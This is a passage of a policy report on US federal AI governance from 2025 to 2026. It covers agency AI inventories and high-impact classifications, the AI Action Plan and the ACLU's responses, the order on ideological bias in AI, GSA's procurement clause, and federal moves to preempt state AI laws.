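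Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to follow the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These changes may well be correct, since an AI office assistant is seldom used to make decisions about members of the public.

Waivers, which had worried the ACLU in 2023, were rare. An agency has little need for one if it can decide that a system is not high-impact. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

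The Justice Department and DHS, which run most of federal law enforcement, had not posted updated inventories, and neither had the departments of Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline in advance.

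DHS had published an AI inventory in January. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the inventory contained the required information. But the entries gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued that DHS and its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Their judgment is harsher than the auditors', but an inventory can include all the required information and still give the public very little detail.

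The best-known case is Mobile Fortify, an app similar to the facial recognition example above. DHS agents use it to photograph people and confirm their identities by matching them against a database. FedScoop described it as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. Because DHS had not updated its inventory, the public could not tell in April whether the department had completed the minimum practices for the app.

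DHS has avoided the stricter label for some other tools. Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, wrote that the department justifies this by arguing that a human reviews the AI's output, and called that argument a fallacy. OMB's text partly supports Froude, because human oversight alone does not exempt a system. But if the reviewer seriously weighs other evidence, the AI may not be a principal basis for the decision. Outsiders can't easily judge how often that happens without better records from DHS.

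The argument extends beyond immigration. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs among the uses presumed to fall within that category. OPM's reading holds only if the AI is not a principal basis for choosing between applicants.

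In October, DHS updated its AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including the bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). M-25-21 allows waivers only for the minimum practices. It has no list of banned uses, so the bans were DHS's own.

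## The July 2025 Action Plan compared with the ACLU's requests

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline in Trump's January order. Most of the plan concerns private industry, data centers, chips and foreign policy. One short section covers how civilian agencies use AI, the subject of the March letter (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In that section, the White House urged agencies to use much more AI but added very little to the safeguards OMB had kept in April.

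The plan does not bind agencies. It consists of "recommended policy actions", and its three signatories wrote in the introduction, which Chiang reproduces online, that its objective was to "articulate policy recommendations". Agencies have to follow a recommendation only if someone with authority over them requires it. Trump did so for the recommendation on ideological bias, in an order he issued the day the plan came out.

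### What the plan offers on the ACLU's subjects

The White House praised OMB for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration", whereas the ACLU had praised OMB in April for the rules it kept. The White House wanted OMB and the agencies to revise or repeal any memoranda and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", though it did not propose changing M-25-21. That memorandum is about deploying AI, so OMB could have used the recommendation to cut the minimum practices. In *What to know about America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb expected "more (and potentially more drastic) changes from OMB". OMB has since added purchasing rules but has apparently left the minimum practices unchanged.

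The plan's most sweeping recommendation on federal adoption would require agencies, as far as practicable, to give advanced language models, and training in them, to every employee whose work could benefit. The White House also wanted more AI pilots at "High Impact Service Providers", the government's name for its large public-facing programs, where a software error can cause someone to lose a benefit. Some of these pilots could go ahead with fewer safeguards under M-25-21's exemption for pilots.

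On transparency, the plan uses the AI use case inventories mainly to help officials. Agencies would get a catalog of each other's AI uses, based on the inventories, to help them choose products. That might encourage agencies to write better entries. But the plan does nothing for outsiders who use the inventories, and it does not restore notice of adverse decisions.

The plan comes closest to the ACLU's requests on testing. The White House recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate their AI, including for "compliance with existing law". Existing law includes civil rights law, so agencies could use the guidelines to look for discrimination. The plan also supports test sites in real-world settings and research into why models behave as they do. It does not require impact assessments, independent review or human appeals,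 though M-25-21 already covered those.

The White House accepted part of the ACLU's argument about trust, blaming slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It proposed a "try-first" culture, with special programs in which companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools, whereas the ACLU wanted agencies to test tools before deploying them.

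The plan includes no measures against discrimination by algorithms. It mentions civil liberties in a passage on scientific datasets, but not in the section on agencies' use of AI. In April, OMB had told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" as they adopted AI.

The plan also does not limit government surveillance. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said in a White House (2025) release that the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI" and that the plan was a roadmap for doing so. The text contains little that would serve this goal. The plan mentions facial recognition in connection with international agreements, as *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy* notes, but does not recommend that federal police use it carefully. Its recommendations for courts address deepfakes offered as evidence. The White House also proposed a new AI assurance standard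 for intelligence agencies, but its stated aim was to secure AI systems against malicious inputs rather than to protect people from their use.

On procurement, the Action Plan called for the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, to build a "toolbox" from which agencies could choose among models that comply with privacy and transparency laws. It did not restore the vendor duties OMB had dropped in April, such as promptly reporting malfunctions, and its main new demand on vendors concerned ideology.

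### The ACLU's charges against the plan

The ACLU responded the same day with a statement from Cody Venzke, who called the plan's measures "harmful and unlawful" and urged the administration to rescind them. The statement does not mention M-25-21, the inventories or the minimum practices. Much of it concerns state laws, probably because the plan threatened those more directly than it did the federal rules.

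Venzke argued that Congress had "overwhelmingly rejected this approach" in a 99-1 Senate vote, and that 17 Republican governors had opposed it. The vote was on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put in that summer's budget bill. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the proposal would have tied states' broadband money to compliance. The Senate removed the moratorium about three weeks before the plan came out. Senators opposed it, but "Congress" slightly overstates the opposition, since the House had passed a version of the bill that included a moratorium. Rejecting a ban also doesn't make every milder measure illegal. Venzke's argument that the president was acting without a statute is stronger, because agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants.

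The plan's condition on federal money is milder than Venzke's statement suggests. Venzke said the administration was "cutting off" AI-related funds to states with robust protections. The White House recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, and limit them if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It said the aim was to avoid waste, and that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Trump gave a broader reason that day, saying that with 50 sets of rules, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules".

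The White House did not define "burdensome" or "prudent", or identify the funds at stake. Venzke told CFO Dive that the money could include grants for broadband, schools and local cybersecurity. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expected court challenges if agencies withheld money that Congress had appropriated. The vagueness could have influenced states even if no agency withheld any money, since a legislature can't easily tell which bill would put its grants at risk.

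Venzke also said the plan directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to "review and potentially override" state AI laws. In the plan, the White House asked the FCC to evaluate whether state rules interfere with the agency's duties under the Communications Act of 1934, but did not ask it to override them. The general reason given was that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". In December, Trump told the commission's chairman to consider a federal standard that would preempt state laws, which supports Venzke's "potentially".

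The charge about NIST accurately describes what the White House wanted. It wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organizations use to identify and reduce the risks of AI. It argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression. Venzke warned that the deletions "could preclude" developers from considering discriminatory harms. That overstates the effect, because the framework is voluntary and companies can test for whatever they like. More likely, developers who follow the framework closely would get less encouragement to look for discrimination.

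Venzke's last criticism was of the requirement that models the government buys be "free from top-down ideological bias", which he said might end up censoring how AI can discuss race, gender, climate or inequality. The likelihood of that depends mostly on the order Trump signed to carry out the requirement.

### The order on ideological bias and what followed

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump directed agency heads to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires neutrality, so a model may not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

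Trump's reasons were partly about accuracy. He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which is a fault in a picture meant to be historically accurate. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid those subjects, much as Venzke feared. The order does limit this risk. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing things such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market.

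OMB had 120 days to issue guidance and took about three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. The rules exclude national security systems and expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

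An agency that wants more can request the results of a vendor's bias tests, and OMB gives the example of a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. In April, OMB had stopped telling agencies to seek bias test results from vendors, so the memorandum restores part of an old safeguard for a different purpose. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

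GSA then drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which included the neutrality rule. The draft would also require vendors to license their AI for "any lawful government purpose" and prohibit the AI from refusing a task because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. These requirements worried civil rights groups more than the neutrality rule did.

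The ACLU was one of six groups that objected to the draft clause on 31 March 2026, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). They argued that "lawful" is a weak limit because the law has gaps. For example, few rules restrict agencies' purchases of sensitive data about Americans, and agencies read the constitutional limits on location tracking narrowly. The groups' requests went well beyond the ACLU's March 2025 letter. They wanted GSA to ban particular uses, such as mass surveillance and the automated denial of benefits without human review, and they wanted agencies to give public notice before using AI to monitor people.

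GSA also had a reasonable concern, since an agency can hardly rely on software whose maker may later decide which government work it approves of. The groups' answer was to let vendors write specific limits into the contract, so both sides would know them in advance.

The groups called terms in the neutrality rule such as "ideological" so broad as to be meaningless. They said the ban, read literally, could cover support for free speech or due process. They wanted GSA to require compliance with civil rights law instead. They also praised parts of the draft, including human oversight and a ban on training AI with government data.

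After another draft and a second round of comments, GSA issued the clause in the fall of 2026 as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) found that the clause had dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

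Two ACLU allies were relieved but not fully satisfied. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the pared-back text left less room for political misuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that nobody knows what "ideological content" means.

Will does not mention a list of banned uses or public notice of surveillance among the changes. Will also does not report whether GSA kept the "any lawful government purpose" license. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026), a law firm alert, the clause overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it.

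The clause applies to language models and products built on them. Most of the systems the ACLU has worried about longest, such as facial recognition and fraud scoring, are usually neither, so M-25-22 remains the more important purchasing rule for them.

### Federal action against state laws

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and deny some broadband money to states that have them, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order made the plan's vague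 funding recommendation much more concrete, so the ACLU's July warning now looks more justified.

Trump gave three reasons: 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially startups; some states regulate beyond their borders; and some laws force AI to be biased. His example of the last was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That argument fits a chatbot answering a factual question better than software that scores job applicants, because a hiring score is a prediction or judgment that can be both unfair and wrong.

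Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation, but told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The second exception covers systems like the Idaho benefits formula that the ACLU had challenged in court. It applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force.

Colorado weakened its law after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, but before any court ruled on it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). OMB did roughly the reverse in April 2025, when it kept most of the testing and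 dropped notice.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's when the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Congress had not settled the question by late November. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave in place rules for those who use AI. Trahan now wants to let states keep stronger protections, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

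### Did the comments change anything?

Several outcomes match what the ACLU requested. OMB kept most of the minimum practices, the White House found a use for the inventories, and GSA removed most of the language on unbiased AI. These matches don't show that the ACLU influenced the decisions. Congress required the inventories, and OMB may have wanted to keep the testing rules anyway. Companies also disliked GSA's draft, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the final text included changes industry groups had requested.

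A match with a specific, unusual request is better evidence of influence. In July 2026, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. Will reported that GSA's final clause contains a definition with nearly the same criteria. The similarity doesn't prove influence, but coincidence seems unlikely. The ACLU has no comparable success in the Action Plan, which omits the March letter's most distinctive suggestion, machine-readable inventories.

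*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI consultations, including proposed rules and RFIs. Allowing for length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while civil society groups, universities and governments cited more research and law. The ACLU's March letter fits this pattern, as it quotes frequently from statutes and executive orders. The study did not measure whether officials used what commenters supplied.

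Tran and colleagues review earlier research on the influence of comments. Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, which Love attributes partly to their wanting a record they can defend in court. Other studies found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect.

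Most of this work concerns binding rules, so it may not apply well to the Action Plan. OSTP had less reason to engage with critics because it had no final rule to defend in court. But an RFI comes early, when officials may not have made up their minds, so a good idea could have more effect then than after an agency has published a draft. This effect would be very hard to detect, since OSTP did not have to credit anyone.
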